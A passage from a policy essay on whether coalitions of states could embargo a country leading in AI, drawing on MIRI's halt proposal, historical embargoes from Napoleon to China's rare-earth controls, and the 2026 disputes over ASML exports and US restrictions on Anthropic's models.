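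Scher and colleagues don't think the United States or China can stop alone. If the United States did, they estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They expect the two powers together to have enough influence to bring other countries in or hold them back.

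New members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for approved uses, and poorer countries would get technical help and pay a smaller share of the costs. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips and the machines that make them, and members would ban those countries' AI services. If a country outside the coalition started working towards superintelligence, the coalition could add sanctions and eventually disable its hardware.

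MIRI also plans for members that want to leave. A departing state would have 12 months to help neutralise its large chip clusters and anything else that would let it build superintelligence, and the coalition could still act against it afterwards. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds a way to settle disputes, so that a quarrel need not end in withdrawal. The exit rule is meant to remove the main reason for leaving, because a country that wanted to race would first have to give up the means to do it. An embargo coalition would find this rule hard to copy, because a supplier that leaves can simply start selling again, and its partners can't ask it to dismantle its factories first.

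MIRI's coalition would include both superpowers, so it would have far more power than a coalition of middle powers, and no one outside it could easily buy off its members. But the proposal assumes that the leader agrees to stop, and getting that agreement is the hardest part of the problem. A country whose economy was already growing much faster than the others would have the most to lose by joining. If it refused and its rival joined, the coalition would become an embargo on the leader by nearly every other country, which is the best case for the embargoing states in Davidson's arithmetic.

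MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that fear can unite rivals. It compares its plan to wartime alliances between enemies, such as Britain and the Soviet Union against Germany, and accepts that such coalitions last only as long as the threat. The threat MIRI has in mind is an AI that nobody controls, which would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. A leading country that kept control of its AI would be a different kind of threat, because it could split other states by being friendly to some and hostile to others.

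*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper on the same choice, finds that a halt can serve a superpower's interests if it fears catastrophe more than it values supremacy. It describes the room for such a halt as limited now, but with signs of change. Scher and colleagues likewise say the political will does not yet exist.

Some politicians want a coalition. Amadori reports that more than 70 British politicians from several parties have asked the prime minister to lead an international agreement prohibiting superintelligence. Politicians give up very little by signing such an appeal, however. The campaign group ControlAI, where Amadori works, wants a coalition of countries that could use inspections and sanctions to prevent superintelligence. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) also describes growing support in London,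 in an effort led by Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords.

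## How long past embargoes on strong economies lasted

Past embargoes are a rough test of the game-theoretic reasons to expect an embargo coalition to break up. Governments have imposed sanctions hundreds of times since 1914, but usually a large country was punishing a small one, so most cases are a poor guide to an embargo on the United States or China. A few embargoes targeted strong economies, and they lasted from less than a month to 44 years.

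### How often sanctions work

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues judged 204 uses of sanctions between 1914 and 2000 and rated 34% as at least partly successful. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the state imposing sanctions got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, so sanctions could qualify by making a modest contribution to a partial result. Not all the cases were embargoes, since in 53 of them the only measure was financial, usually a cut in aid.

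| Aim | Cases | Success rate | Average length of successes | Average length of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 43 | 51% | 3.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Change of regime | 80 | 31% | 5.4 years | 8.0 years |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% | 1.3 years | 6.1 years |
| Weakening the target's military power | 29 | 31% | 6.2 years | 11.7 years |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% | 3.7 years | 9.8 years |
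| All | 204 | 34% | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

Weakening a country's military power is the closest of these aims to slowing the leader. Embargoes achieved it nine times, but in seven of those cases the embargoing states also used force, threatened to use it or took covert action.

Failed sanctions lasted nearly twice as long as successful ones, partly because governments hate to admit failure and lift them. Sanctions also dragged on when another major power helped the target, lasting more than 13 years on average, compared with less than six when none did. Hufbauer and colleagues advise governments to start with the harshest measures they intend to use, because a slow build-up gives the target time to find other suppliers. That is hard to do when the aim is ambitious, because such aims usually need several countries to agree, which takes time.

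The political scientist Robert Pape thought even a 34% success rate was far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the data, which had 115 cases and 40 successes, and accepted only five of the successes, which would lower the success rate to about 4%. Pape concluded that force or the threat of force had settled 18 of the other 35, that the target had made no real concession in eight, that six were ordinary trade disputes, and that three were too unclear to judge. Some of Pape's own judgements are also debatable. Britain and France withdrew from Suez in 1956 under both American financial pressure and Soviet nuclear threats. Pape credits the Soviet threats, but many historians give more weight to the run on the pound.

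Counting only imposed sanctions understates how well sanctions work. A country that expects an embargo to hurt may give in when threatened, so sanctions mostly fall on countries that had already decided to hold out. Suppose 100 governments are threatened with sanctions. Forty give in at once, and sanctions later persuade 15 of the other 60. The sanctions worked in only a quarter of the cases where they were imposed, but threats and sanctions together worked in 55 of the 100.

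Two newer datasets are larger. The Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset (TIES), which Bapat and Morgan helped build, has 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005 and includes threats that never led to sanctions. The Global Sanctions Database starts in 1950, and its success ratings are based largely on what governments themselves announced. In that database, the success rate rose until about 1995 and then fell.

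This evidence is a weak guide to embargoes on strong economies, because in the median case in the 2007 data the embargoing side's economy was about 105 times as large as the target's. In one of the few exceptions, Canada stopped selling uranium to the European Community and Japan in 1977 until they accepted stricter safeguards against its use in weapons. Both had far larger economies than Canada and both accepted, but the demand was modest. Hufbauer and colleagues warn against expecting as much from sanctions on very large countries that are "strong, stable, hostile, and autocratic", a description that would fit China better than the United States if either led in AI.

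These studies also measure success by concessions, not delay. Pape leaves out what he calls strategic embargoes, which deny an enemy particular goods to hold back its armed forces, because they aren't meant to change the enemy's mind. By that reasoning, the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War succeeded as economic warfare, since it weakened the German war effort, but failed as a sanction, since Germany surrendered only when it was losing on the battlefield. An embargo meant to delay a country can therefore look like a long failure in the data even while it is working.

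### Napoleon's Continental System

The closest parallel to an embargo on an AI leader is Napoleon's embargo on Britain, which in 1806 led the world in cotton spinning, iron and steam power. Napoleon could not invade Britain because he had lost much of his fleet at Trafalgar the year before, so he tried to ruin its trade. The Berlin Decree of November 1806 closed the ports of France and its allies to British goods. Napoleon expected Britain to run short of gold once it could no longer sell to Europe, and then to ask for peace.

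Few states joined Napoleon's embargo on Britain willingly. Prussia and Russia joined after losing wars to France, and Denmark joined after a British fleet bombarded Copenhagen. When Portugal refused, Napoleon invaded it. By the end of 1810, nearly every government on the continent had closed its ports to Britain, at least officially.

Smugglers got British goods past Napoleon's embargo. The British seized the small North Sea island of Heligoland in 1807 and stocked it with goods for the German coast, and they used Malta the same way for the Mediterranean. Customs officers took bribes. Louis Bourrienne, Napoleon's envoy in Hamburg, later claimed to have let in English cloth and leather to make uniforms for the French army. Napoleon's brother, the king of Holland, enforced the ban so weakly that France annexed the country in 1810.

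Napoleon also broke the embargo himself. After a bad British harvest, he licensed French grain sales to Britain because he thought Britain would have to pay in gold. In 1810 he expanded the licences and let in colonial sugar and coffee, much of it handled by British traders, while charging very high duties. French merchants and the French treasury took most of the profits, while allied governments still had to turn British ships away.

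Russia suffered more than most, because Britain had been the main buyer of its timber, hemp and flax. It stayed in the system for about three and a half years. In December 1810 Tsar Alexander I opened Russian ports to neutral ships, many of which carried British goods, and put heavy duties on French luxuries. Napoleon invaded in 1812, partly to force Russia back in, and after his army was destroyed, the other members left too. The system formally ended when he abdicated in 1814, more than seven years after it began.

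Napoleon's embargo hurt Britain. British exports fell in 1808, and they fell by about a third from 1810 to 1811, though by then the United States had also closed its market. Unemployed textile workers rioted and broke machines. But British merchants found new customers in Latin America, and Britain never asked for peace. The embargo also gave some of its members a chance to catch up. The economist Réka Juhász found that the parts of France most cut off from British competition expanded mechanised cotton spinning the most. States that used an embargo on an AI leader to build their own AI and robot industries might gain in the same way, if they could do so without the leader's help.

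The comparison is weakest on speed. Britain's economy was growing by at most 2% a year, so after seven years it would have been at most about 15% larger. An economy growing at 30% a year would be more than six times as large. Napoleon also targeted Britain's exports, but an automated economy would have little need for foreign customers. Refusing to sell the leading country something it needs would be more effective, but Napoleon mostly lacked that option.

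### The American embargo of 1807–09

President Thomas Jefferson separately tried to use trade against the same target. He wanted Britain and France to stop seizing American merchant ships, and Britain to stop forcing American sailors into its navy, so in December 1807 Congress kept American ships in port.

The United States imposed the embargo alone, so it had no coalition to hold together, but Americans evaded the law. They took timber and flour over the border to Canada and moved goods through Spanish Florida. Captains who had permission to sail along the coast claimed that storms had blown them to the Caribbean. Napoleon seized American ships that reached French ports, on the pretext that they must be British ships in disguise because the embargo barred American ships from sailing there. In January 1809 Congress gave customs officers sweeping powers to seize goods on suspicion, which made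 the law even less popular. Congress repealed the embargo two months later. Irwin puts the loss at about 5% of national output.

Britain had conceded nothing. It was short of American cotton, but Spain's revolt against Napoleon in 1808 opened Spanish America to British exporters just when they needed new buyers.

The United States got better results from a narrower embargo. In 1811 it banned British imports but let its own farmers keep exporting, so the policy cost Americans less and lasted longer. British manufacturers, hurt by a slump, petitioned Parliament to change course. In June 1812 the British government announced that it would suspend the rules under which its navy seized American ships. Congress declared war two days later, before the news could cross the Atlantic. The import ban was only one of several causes of the slump, so it may not fully explain Britain's decision.

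Jefferson's embargo shows how quickly a democracy can abandon a ban that hurts its own exporters, even when it has no ally to blame or bargain with. But the United States was a minor economy facing the world's leading industrial power, and Britain could buy most of what the United States sold from other countries. A country that controlled a supply Britain could not replace would have had much more leverage.

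### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

In 1949 the United States and six West European countries set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep technology with military uses from the Soviet bloc. It had 17 members by the end, including Japan and Australia. The members agreed on lists of goods, such as computers and precision machine tools, that none would export to the bloc without the consent of all the others. There was no treaty, and each government enforced the lists through its own laws.

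The United States held CoCom together by giving its allies economic and military aid, which a 1951 law threatened to end for countries that sold banned goods to the Soviet bloc. But the Europeans wanted to trade, so the United States had to accept shorter lists of banned goods than it wanted, and CoCom cut the lists heavily in 1954 and 1958. Britain dropped the stricter rules for China in 1957 without waiting for American agreement, and other members followed.

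America's allies refused to go much further than CoCom's controls. In 1982 President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment for a gas pipeline from Siberia, and applied the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American firms and to companies that used American technology under licence. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy backed their own companies, and Reagan lifted the ban after five months, though CoCom's narrower controls continued.

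Companies also violated the embargo. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers. The sales became public only in 1987. Soviet spies also stole a lot of technology.

Hufbauer and colleagues cite CoCom as an example of wide cooperation that didn't bring success. Its record looks better if the aim was to delay. Soviet computers stayed years behind Western ones, and Soviet engineers spent much of their effort copying old IBM designs. It is impossible to know how much of this CoCom caused, since Soviet planners could have held back their computer industry without it. CoCom closed in 1994, more than two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

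An embargo on China's access to advanced chips would have a lot in common with CoCom, which the United States also organised. But CoCom's members were richer than their target and had most of the useful technology. By staying in, they gave up some sales to a country that was falling behind. An AI leader would have the best technology, and trading partners that embargoed it would give up more each year.

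### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973, while Israel was at war with Egypt and Syria, Arab oil exporters agreed to cut production by 5% a month until Israel left the territory it had occupied in 1967. Within days they stopped selling oil to the United States, which was sending Israel weapons, and soon to the Netherlands.

The Arab exporters' ban on selling oil to particular countries achieved very little, because a barrel of oil from one country can replace a barrel from another. Oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that weren't banned and other oil to the United States and the Netherlands. Iran, which isn't an Arab country, kept selling. The production cuts did much more harm, because they raised the price for every buyer, from about $3 a barrel to nearly $12.

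The embargo's members also earned far more by selling less oil, a rare advantage for states imposing an embargo. Even so, Iraq refused to join the production cuts. The others lifted the ban on the United States in March 1974, after five months, and the ban on the Netherlands that July. By then, American diplomats had arranged for Israeli and Egyptian troops to separate, but Israel still held nearly all the disputed land.

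Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott, in an earlier edition of their study, counted the 1973 Arab oil embargo on the United States and the Netherlands as a success and estimated that it cost the targets 0.4% of their output. Pape counts it as a failure, because neither country changed its policy towards Israel. The exporters had more effect on countries they had only threatened. In November 1973 the European Community called on Israel to end the occupation, and Japan made a similar statement. In return, the exporters spared most of the Community a further cut and later treated Japan as a friendly country.

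The leader could probably get around an embargo on ore or oil in the same way, by outbidding others for supplies from elsewhere. Lithography machines are harder to reroute, because ASML makes only a few dozen of the most advanced ones a year, knows where each one is, and sends its own engineers to install and maintain them.

### China's rare-earth controls

China's recent limits on rare earth exports are the only one of the five cases that involves both of today's likely leaders. The United States had the larger economy, but China refined more than 90% of the world's rare earths. In April 2025, days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these elements and the magnets made from them. Carmakers ran short within weeks, and Ford had to stop a factory in Chicago for a week in May. In June, the United States agreed to lift restrictions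 on chip-design software, ethane and jet-engine parts that it had imposed a few weeks earlier, and China agreed to speed up the licences.

In October 2025, China added five more elements to its export controls and claimed the right to control goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. The United States already had a similar rule, the foreign direct product rule, for goods made abroad with American technology or software. China's announcement came ten days after Washington extended its export blacklist to any company at least half owned by a listed one. Trump responded by threatening an extra 100% tariff.

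Three weeks later Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea and made a deal. China suspended the October controls for a year, before most of them had taken effect. The United States suspended the new blacklist rule for a year, halved a 20% tariff it had justified by citing the fentanyl trade, and paused port fees on Chinese ships. China had used its chokepoint to reverse the latest American measures, but the main controls on advanced chips, which were older and matter most for AI, stayed in place.

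The truce has continued through short extensions. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that on 9 November 2026, a day before the pause on new controls was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027 while it negotiated a longer trade deal. China also suspended until 27 January 2027 a separate ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, three metals used in chips and weapons, but it still bans sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that the licences of April 2025 also remain in force. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi have met three times so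 far in 2026, with another meeting planned at a G20 summit.

Suspending the controls may have suited China better than keeping them. A long embargo would make mines and refineries elsewhere profitable, and the US government had already bought a stake in the American producer MP Materials and guaranteed it a minimum price. *Between War and Words* (Connolly, 2023) describes a similar problem in the 1930s, when fear of sanctions drove Germany, Italy and Japan towards self-sufficiency. China can still threaten to restrict supply by pausing the controls for only two months at a time, while customers go on buying. The licences also let it tighten or loosen supply without announcing a new policy.

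This would work less well if the United States became the leader. China would then want to hold back American growth, and it couldn't do that if it kept lifting its restrictions in exchange for lower tariffs. China would have to turn down offers that grew with the American economy. In 2025 China showed that it is willing to use a chokepoint against a stronger economy, but that is weaker evidence about whether it would keep using one for several years with nothing in return.

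### A German coatings firm

China has used the same method against Europe, in a dispute that reached ASML's suppliers. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong for helping Russia. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) reports that a day later China banned exports of dual-use items (goods with both civilian and military uses) to 14 European organisations. It also told companies abroad not to pass on such goods if they came from China.

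The list included the arms maker Rheinmetall and Sindlhauser Materials, a small German company in ASML's supply chain. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Puts EU Entities in Export Control Watchlist, Targeting Rare-Earth Supply Chains* (2026) describes Sindlhauser as a maker of materials for vacuum coating. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* cites a Bloomberg report from October that Sindlhauser could go out of business within months. The EU was discussing a swap in which it would take one Chinese company off its Russia list and China would release Sindlhauser. The EU would probably have to move first, and all its member states would have to agree.

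On 26 November the EU removed a Chinese company, Yusha Group, from its sanctions list. Xinhua's *China welcomes EU's removal of Chinese firm from sanctions list* (2026) quotes no promise in return, but China's commerce ministry said it was reviewing requests from European companies to come off its own list. Neither side has publicly linked Yusha to Sindlhauser, so it is only an inference that one was exchanged for the other.

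If it was, the EU slightly weakened its sanctions on Russia's suppliers to save one small company. The stakes were tiny compared with those of an embargo on an AI leader, and the EU might hold out longer over something it cared about more. But if China were the leader, it could respond to a Dutch ban on lithography machines in a similar way, by cutting off a few of ASML's suppliers in other countries and leaving those countries' governments to argue with The Hague. It wouldn't have to withhold something the whole Dutch economy needed.

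### Comparing the five cases

| Embargo | Who imposed it | Who enforced it | Cost to members | What it covered | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continental System | Most of continental Europe | France, by force | High | All British goods | About 7 years |
| US embargo | One country | Its own customs officers | High | Nearly all exports | 14 months |
| CoCom | 7 countries, later 17 | United States, with aid and pressure | Low | Listed technology | 44 years |
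| Arab oil embargo | Arab oil exporters | No single state | None; members gained | One product, a few targets | 5 months against the US |
| China's October 2025 controls | One country | Its own licensing system | Low so far | Rare earths, battery materials and some equipment | Suspended within a month |

The longest-lasting embargo by far was CoCom, which banned a narrow range of goods and cost its members little. The two widest bans hurt their members most, and both lost support for that reason. These cases suggest that an embargo on chipmaking machines would last much longer than a ban on all trade with the leading country. However, five famous cases can't prove a rule, and the Arab embargo ended quickly even though its members were making money.

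An embargo by a single supplier avoids free riding, but that supplier can also end it alone, and the United States in 1809 and China in 2025 both backed down or settled quickly. A coalition that requires unanimity is slower to start an embargo and slower to end one, which is a weakness in bargaining but could help if the aim is delay. CoCom, for example, couldn't release a banned item if any member objected, though Britain still ignored the group over China in 1957.

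A dominant member helps a coalition, but Connolly argues that breadth and unity matter more, and gives Britain in 1914 as an example. British ships carried more than half of the world's seaborne trade, and London financed and insured much of the rest. Britain planned to cut Germany off from all of it at once, but the cabinet soon retreated because of the disruption this caused, and an effective allied campaign took another two years to build. Hufbauer and colleagues find no link on average between a coalition's size and its success. Their results are closer to Connolly's view for aims as large as weakening a military power, where successful cases had more international cooperation than failures.

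Several of these coalitions lasted long enough for an embargo meant to slow an AI leader for one to five years. Russia stayed in the Continental System for three and a half years. But none of the targets grew much faster than the states embargoing them, so the economic loss from staying in didn't keep rising. In the earlier example, the leader's technology would raise a state's growth from 3% to 15% a year. If that state stayed in an embargo for as long as Russia did, its economy would end up about 32% smaller than it would have been with the technology. Russia left because of a loss that was almost certainly smaller, even though leaving risked war with the strongest army in Europe.

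## Whether states that control a vital input use it against a stronger state

China could use its rare earths against the United States partly because it is a great power itself. Most states that control a chokepoint are far weaker than the country they would have to cut off. The Netherlands is the best test of what such a state can do, because ASML's lithography machines are the strongest chokepoint any middle power holds. Dutch governments have restricted ASML's exports several times, always to China and always after the United States pushed them to do it.

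### Why nobody else makes the machines

A lithography machine uses light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical. Shorter wavelengths print smaller features. China still buys DUV immersion machines, which use 193-nanometre light and which only ASML and Nikon of Japan sell. Only ASML makes EUV machines, which use 13.5-nanometre light and which chipmakers need for 5-nanometre chips and anything more advanced.

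EUV light is very hard to make and steer. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of tin a second, each of them twice, and heats them to about 220,000°C. The light source alone has more than 450,000 parts. Air and glass absorb the light, so the machine steers it through a vacuum with mirrors made of hundreds of layers, each only nanometres thick. Only Zeiss supplies these mirrors. ASML's engineers can learn many of the repairs only by doing them in customers' factories. Canon has spent years on a method that stamps the pattern onto the wafer instead, but it still can't make stamps that last.

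Dylan calls ASML a "best case" chokepoint for a middle power. If ASML gives the Netherlands little power over a stronger state, a country that makes gearboxes or mines copper probably has even less.

### What ASML needs from the United States

EUV lithography is partly an American invention. When Congress cut the funding for government research on it in 1996, Intel set up a consortium to continue it. ASML joined a few years later and got a licence to make the machines, while trade tensions with Japan kept Nikon and Canon out. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, the leading American lithography company, and became the only lithography company with access to the American patents.

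ASML still depends on American suppliers and staff. Its subsidiary Cymer builds the EUV light source in San Diego, so the US government can forbid Cymer to export it. Another subsidiary, in San Jose, develops the tools that find defects in wafers, and ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. ASML's machines also run on chips that American companies designed with American software.

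The US can apply its export law to ASML's machines in two ways. Normally, the law covers a foreign product if controlled American parts make up more than a quarter of its value, and the government can lower that threshold to zero. The foreign direct product rule can cover even goods that contain no American parts. Casteels (2026), in *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*, points out that the Netherlands has no comparable rule to use against American companies.

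### The talks of 2022–24

The Netherlands and the United States negotiated for about two years over ASML's sales of DUV immersion machines to China. Dylan, who used to lead policy work at the UK's AI Security Institute, interviewed senior former officials from both governments and coded their answers. The interviews covered whether the Dutch would have restricted exports on the same timetable without American pressure, and why the Americans hadn't used the foreign direct product rule sooner.

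| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks its allies to do the same |
| January 2023 | President Joe Biden raises DUV machines with Prime Minister Mark Rutte, and the two governments reach an unpublished deal |
| June 2023 | The Netherlands requires licences for ASML's three most advanced DUV models |
| September 2023 | The Netherlands issues licences that let ASML keep shipping to China until January 2024 |
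| October 2023 | The United States claims control over older DUV models bound for advanced chip factories if they contain any controlled American parts |
| January 2024 | The Netherlands revokes licences for two of the three advanced models |
| September 2024 | The Netherlands adopts the American rule for the older models, so the United States no longer applies its own |
| December 2024 | The United States uses the foreign direct product rule to control shipments of ASML machines from third countries |

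China bought as many machines as it could in the meantime. Its share of ASML's sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023, and its share of DUV immersion sales from 26% to 45%. ASML reportedly shipped 37 DUV machines to China in October and November 2023. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo confronted ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, that November, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded him too. Even in 2024, 70% of ASML's DUV immersion sales were to China.

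About 19 months passed between the deal and the Dutch rule on older machines. An economy that doubled every year would triple in that time.

Dylan argues that ASML gave the Dutch much less leverage than it seemed to. The United States did restrict its own toolmakers first, which hurt Lam Research in particular. A senior American official called this a "down payment" to show allies that Washington would bear some of the cost, which Lisa Martin's work on sanctions suggests an organiser has to do. The Dutch also got several more months of sales. But the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance, and the Dutch revoked the licences soon after the Americans found out how many machines ASML was shipping.

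The interviews supported the view that American pressure moved the Dutch. One former US official said "the Netherlands was doing this because the United States was forcing them to". Another described the foreign direct product rule as a "pistol on the table". The Americans could have used the rule from the start, but they held back mainly because Biden wanted allies to cooperate voluntarily. They also worried that foreign companies would redesign their products to avoid American parts. None of the former US officials interviewed gave the risk of Dutch retaliation as a reason to wait.

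That last finding comes from people describing their own decisions afterwards, and officials may not like to admit that a small ally worried them. The preview of the study also doesn't give the number of interviewees. Still, the United States acted consistently with their accounts. In October 2023 it claimed control over Dutch machines while the Dutch were still issuing licences, which would have been reckless if it had feared losing access to ASML.

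Dylan concludes that a middle power has leverage only if the stronger state can't easily replace the input and would lose more from going without it than the middle power would lose from withholding it. The middle power must also be able to survive any retaliation, including in other areas such as finance or defence, for as long as the dispute matters. The United States can't easily replace what ASML sells, but a Dutch refusal to sell to it would wreck ASML's business, and the former officials doubted that the Netherlands could win the fight that followed. One said it would take a tolerance for risk that the Dutch had never shown.

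This is a single case, in which the Dutch were deciding whether to join an embargo on China, so they could gain only some sales by defying Washington. They never threatened to cut off the United States, so the study can't show what such a threat would have achieved. A Dutch government that feared American domination might accept much bigger losses.

If the American economy were doubling every year, a year without new Dutch machines would cost the United States far more than it would have in 2023. In that respect, the Dutch would be in a stronger position. But the United States would also have far more to offer or threaten, so the Netherlands would find it harder to hold out.

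### The MATCH Act

The dispute over China resumed in April 2026, when members of both American parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. It would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China and restrict five named Chinese chip companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, after which the United States would apply its own to their companies.

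The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill on 22 April. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text offered that day, would give allies 240 days, with one possible 60-day extension. Press reports in November still gave the deadline as 150 days. The amendment would cover foreign machines with any controlled American content and require licences to repair machines already in advanced Chinese chip factories.

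It also deals with defection. If an ally adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own controls on that ally's machines, but would have to reimpose them within 60 days if the ally later weakened its controls. Barrett identified the problem that coalition members often don't want to punish a member that leaves. Here the punishment would suit the United States, because the US government already stops American toolmakers from making many of the same sales, and those companies don't want ASML to take their customers.

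The repair rules could matter more than the ban on new machines. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that two Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion. But without ASML's maintenance, Chinese factories would start to produce more faulty chips within 12 to 18 months. A repair ban would also hurt ASML, whose finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full ban could cut revenue by 14 to 15% and operating income by 16 to 17%.

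The MATCH Act looked unlikely to pass until November 2026, when a scandal over smuggled Nvidia chips weakened the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) describes Huang as perhaps Washington's most influential opponent of tougher controls. Congress then considered adding the act to the annual defence bill, which it aims to pass before the end of the year.

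The Dutch government called the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable". Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), relaying Politico. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies should agree on controls, "not impose" them on each other, and that existing European controls had "no leakage". Germany has its own reason to object, since the German firms Zeiss and Trumpf would lose business along with ASML. The Dutch parliament also wrote to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

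The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, then arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December. By then, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026), the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego already thought the bill too broad and had said it might have to wait until 2027.

So far, the Europeans have fought the bill with letters, visits and joint statements. None of these reports mentions a threat to stop selling machines to American factories, even though the United States is threatening to take control of ASML's exports.

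### What the dispute means for an embargo on China

If China became the leader, the United States could probably stop ASML from selling to it whether or not the Dutch agreed, so the Dutch couldn't simply leave the embargo as members of the coalitions described earlier could. ASML says it can track every EUV machine through a remote connection, so enforcement should be easier than it was for Napoleon's customs officers. But in July the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML that Washington believed an EUV machine might have reached China, which ASML denied.

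The Dutch object to the ban because it would cover older machines and repairs. They aren't asking to sell EUV machines to China. China provided 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, or about €11 billion, though Reiners gives its share as about a fifth, which may be a more recent figure. The Dutch objection fits the record of past embargoes, in which narrow bans lasted longer than wide ones.

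European governments also have different goals from Washington. Reiners argues that they have no interest in weakening China's AI industry and benefit when it competes with American AI companies. They also have to worry about retaliation, because China could punish the Netherlands to discourage others from siding with the United States. Critics of the bill ask why ASML should give up sales when Nvidia still sells some advanced chips to China.

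The United States might be the least reliable member of an embargo it organised against China. Reiners expects the White House to have a lot of discretion over how strictly it enforces the MATCH Act, and President Trump wants good relations with President Xi. If the embargo depended on American pressure, it would last only as long as the American president wanted it to.

Most of this evidence comes from a period when China's economy was growing at an ordinary rate. If it began to grow by 30% a year, European governments would have more reason to fear China, but Chinese factories would offer ASML far more money. We can't tell from the dispute which effect would be larger, but it suggests that the United States wouldn't wait for European governments to decide.

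### Three weeks without Fable 5

In June 2026 the United States gave its allies a reason to think about using their chokepoints. On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreigners, inside or outside the country, from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* says officials feared that users could get around the models' safety controls. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. The government lifted the restrictions nearly three weeks later, after negotiating with the company.

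European politicians were angry. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister who is running for president, warned that a country dependent on others for technology could be "unplugged overnight". Another presidential candidate, Gabriel Attal, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, complained that a foreign government had switched off a model that British hospitals were testing. All three were outside government, and they and others mostly demanded more home-grown AI.

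Official bodies took the same position. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) called for more European digital autonomy. The European Commission had announced a plan for this earlier in June, before the order. The Commission aimed for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, AI and software over ten years, but Fortune (2026) reported that it hadn't confirmed where the money would come from.

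Neither Bracy nor AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) mentions any allied government threatening to withhold machines, chips or materials, though one could have done so in private. But on 23 June, while the models were still unavailable, Sjoerdsma was in Washington to ask Lutnick and members of Congress not to tighten the limits on ASML's sales to China, according to The Star's *The Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs* (2026). He told an interviewer that it was "exceptional" for him to take such concerns to Congress. Casteels takes the visit as a sign that the United States had the leverage. The EU still joined Pax Silica later that month.

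This was a weak test of whether allies would ever retaliate. AI Frontiers argued at the time that Europe was losing little, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable and still available, and that the United States would probably restore access soon. American customers had also lost the models. AI Frontiers thought the US government might have been trying to stop Anthropic from releasing Fable 5 at all, and had used export controls because they were available. Allied governments had no strong reason to risk a trade war over an order that might not have been aimed at them and could soon be lifted.

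The June episode showed that allies had no joint plan ready. If the leader's economy were doubling every year, even a few months spent making one would leave them much further behind. The episode doesn't show how they would respond to a permanent cut-off.

### Proposals to trade machines for AI

Some writers think the allies should prepare such a plan. After the order, Judith Dada suggested in *The Economist* that middle powers pool what they control and use it to bargain for access to American AI. In guywj's description of the idea in *The Future's Not Set*, the Netherlands would contribute ASML, South Korea its high-bandwidth memory, and Japan its chipmaking equipment. Canada and Norway would contribute energy, Germany industrial data, and Britain talent and security expertise. The United States can easily outlast any one of these countries, but would find doing without all of them harder.

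The blogger guywj likes the plan because it is cheap. The chokepoints already exist, whereas the joint frontier model that Leicht described would cost far more and might not work. Washington could break up either project by making separate deals with its members. Bargaining together first would test whether the members can resist such deals before they spend money on the model, which they could still build if the coalition survived.

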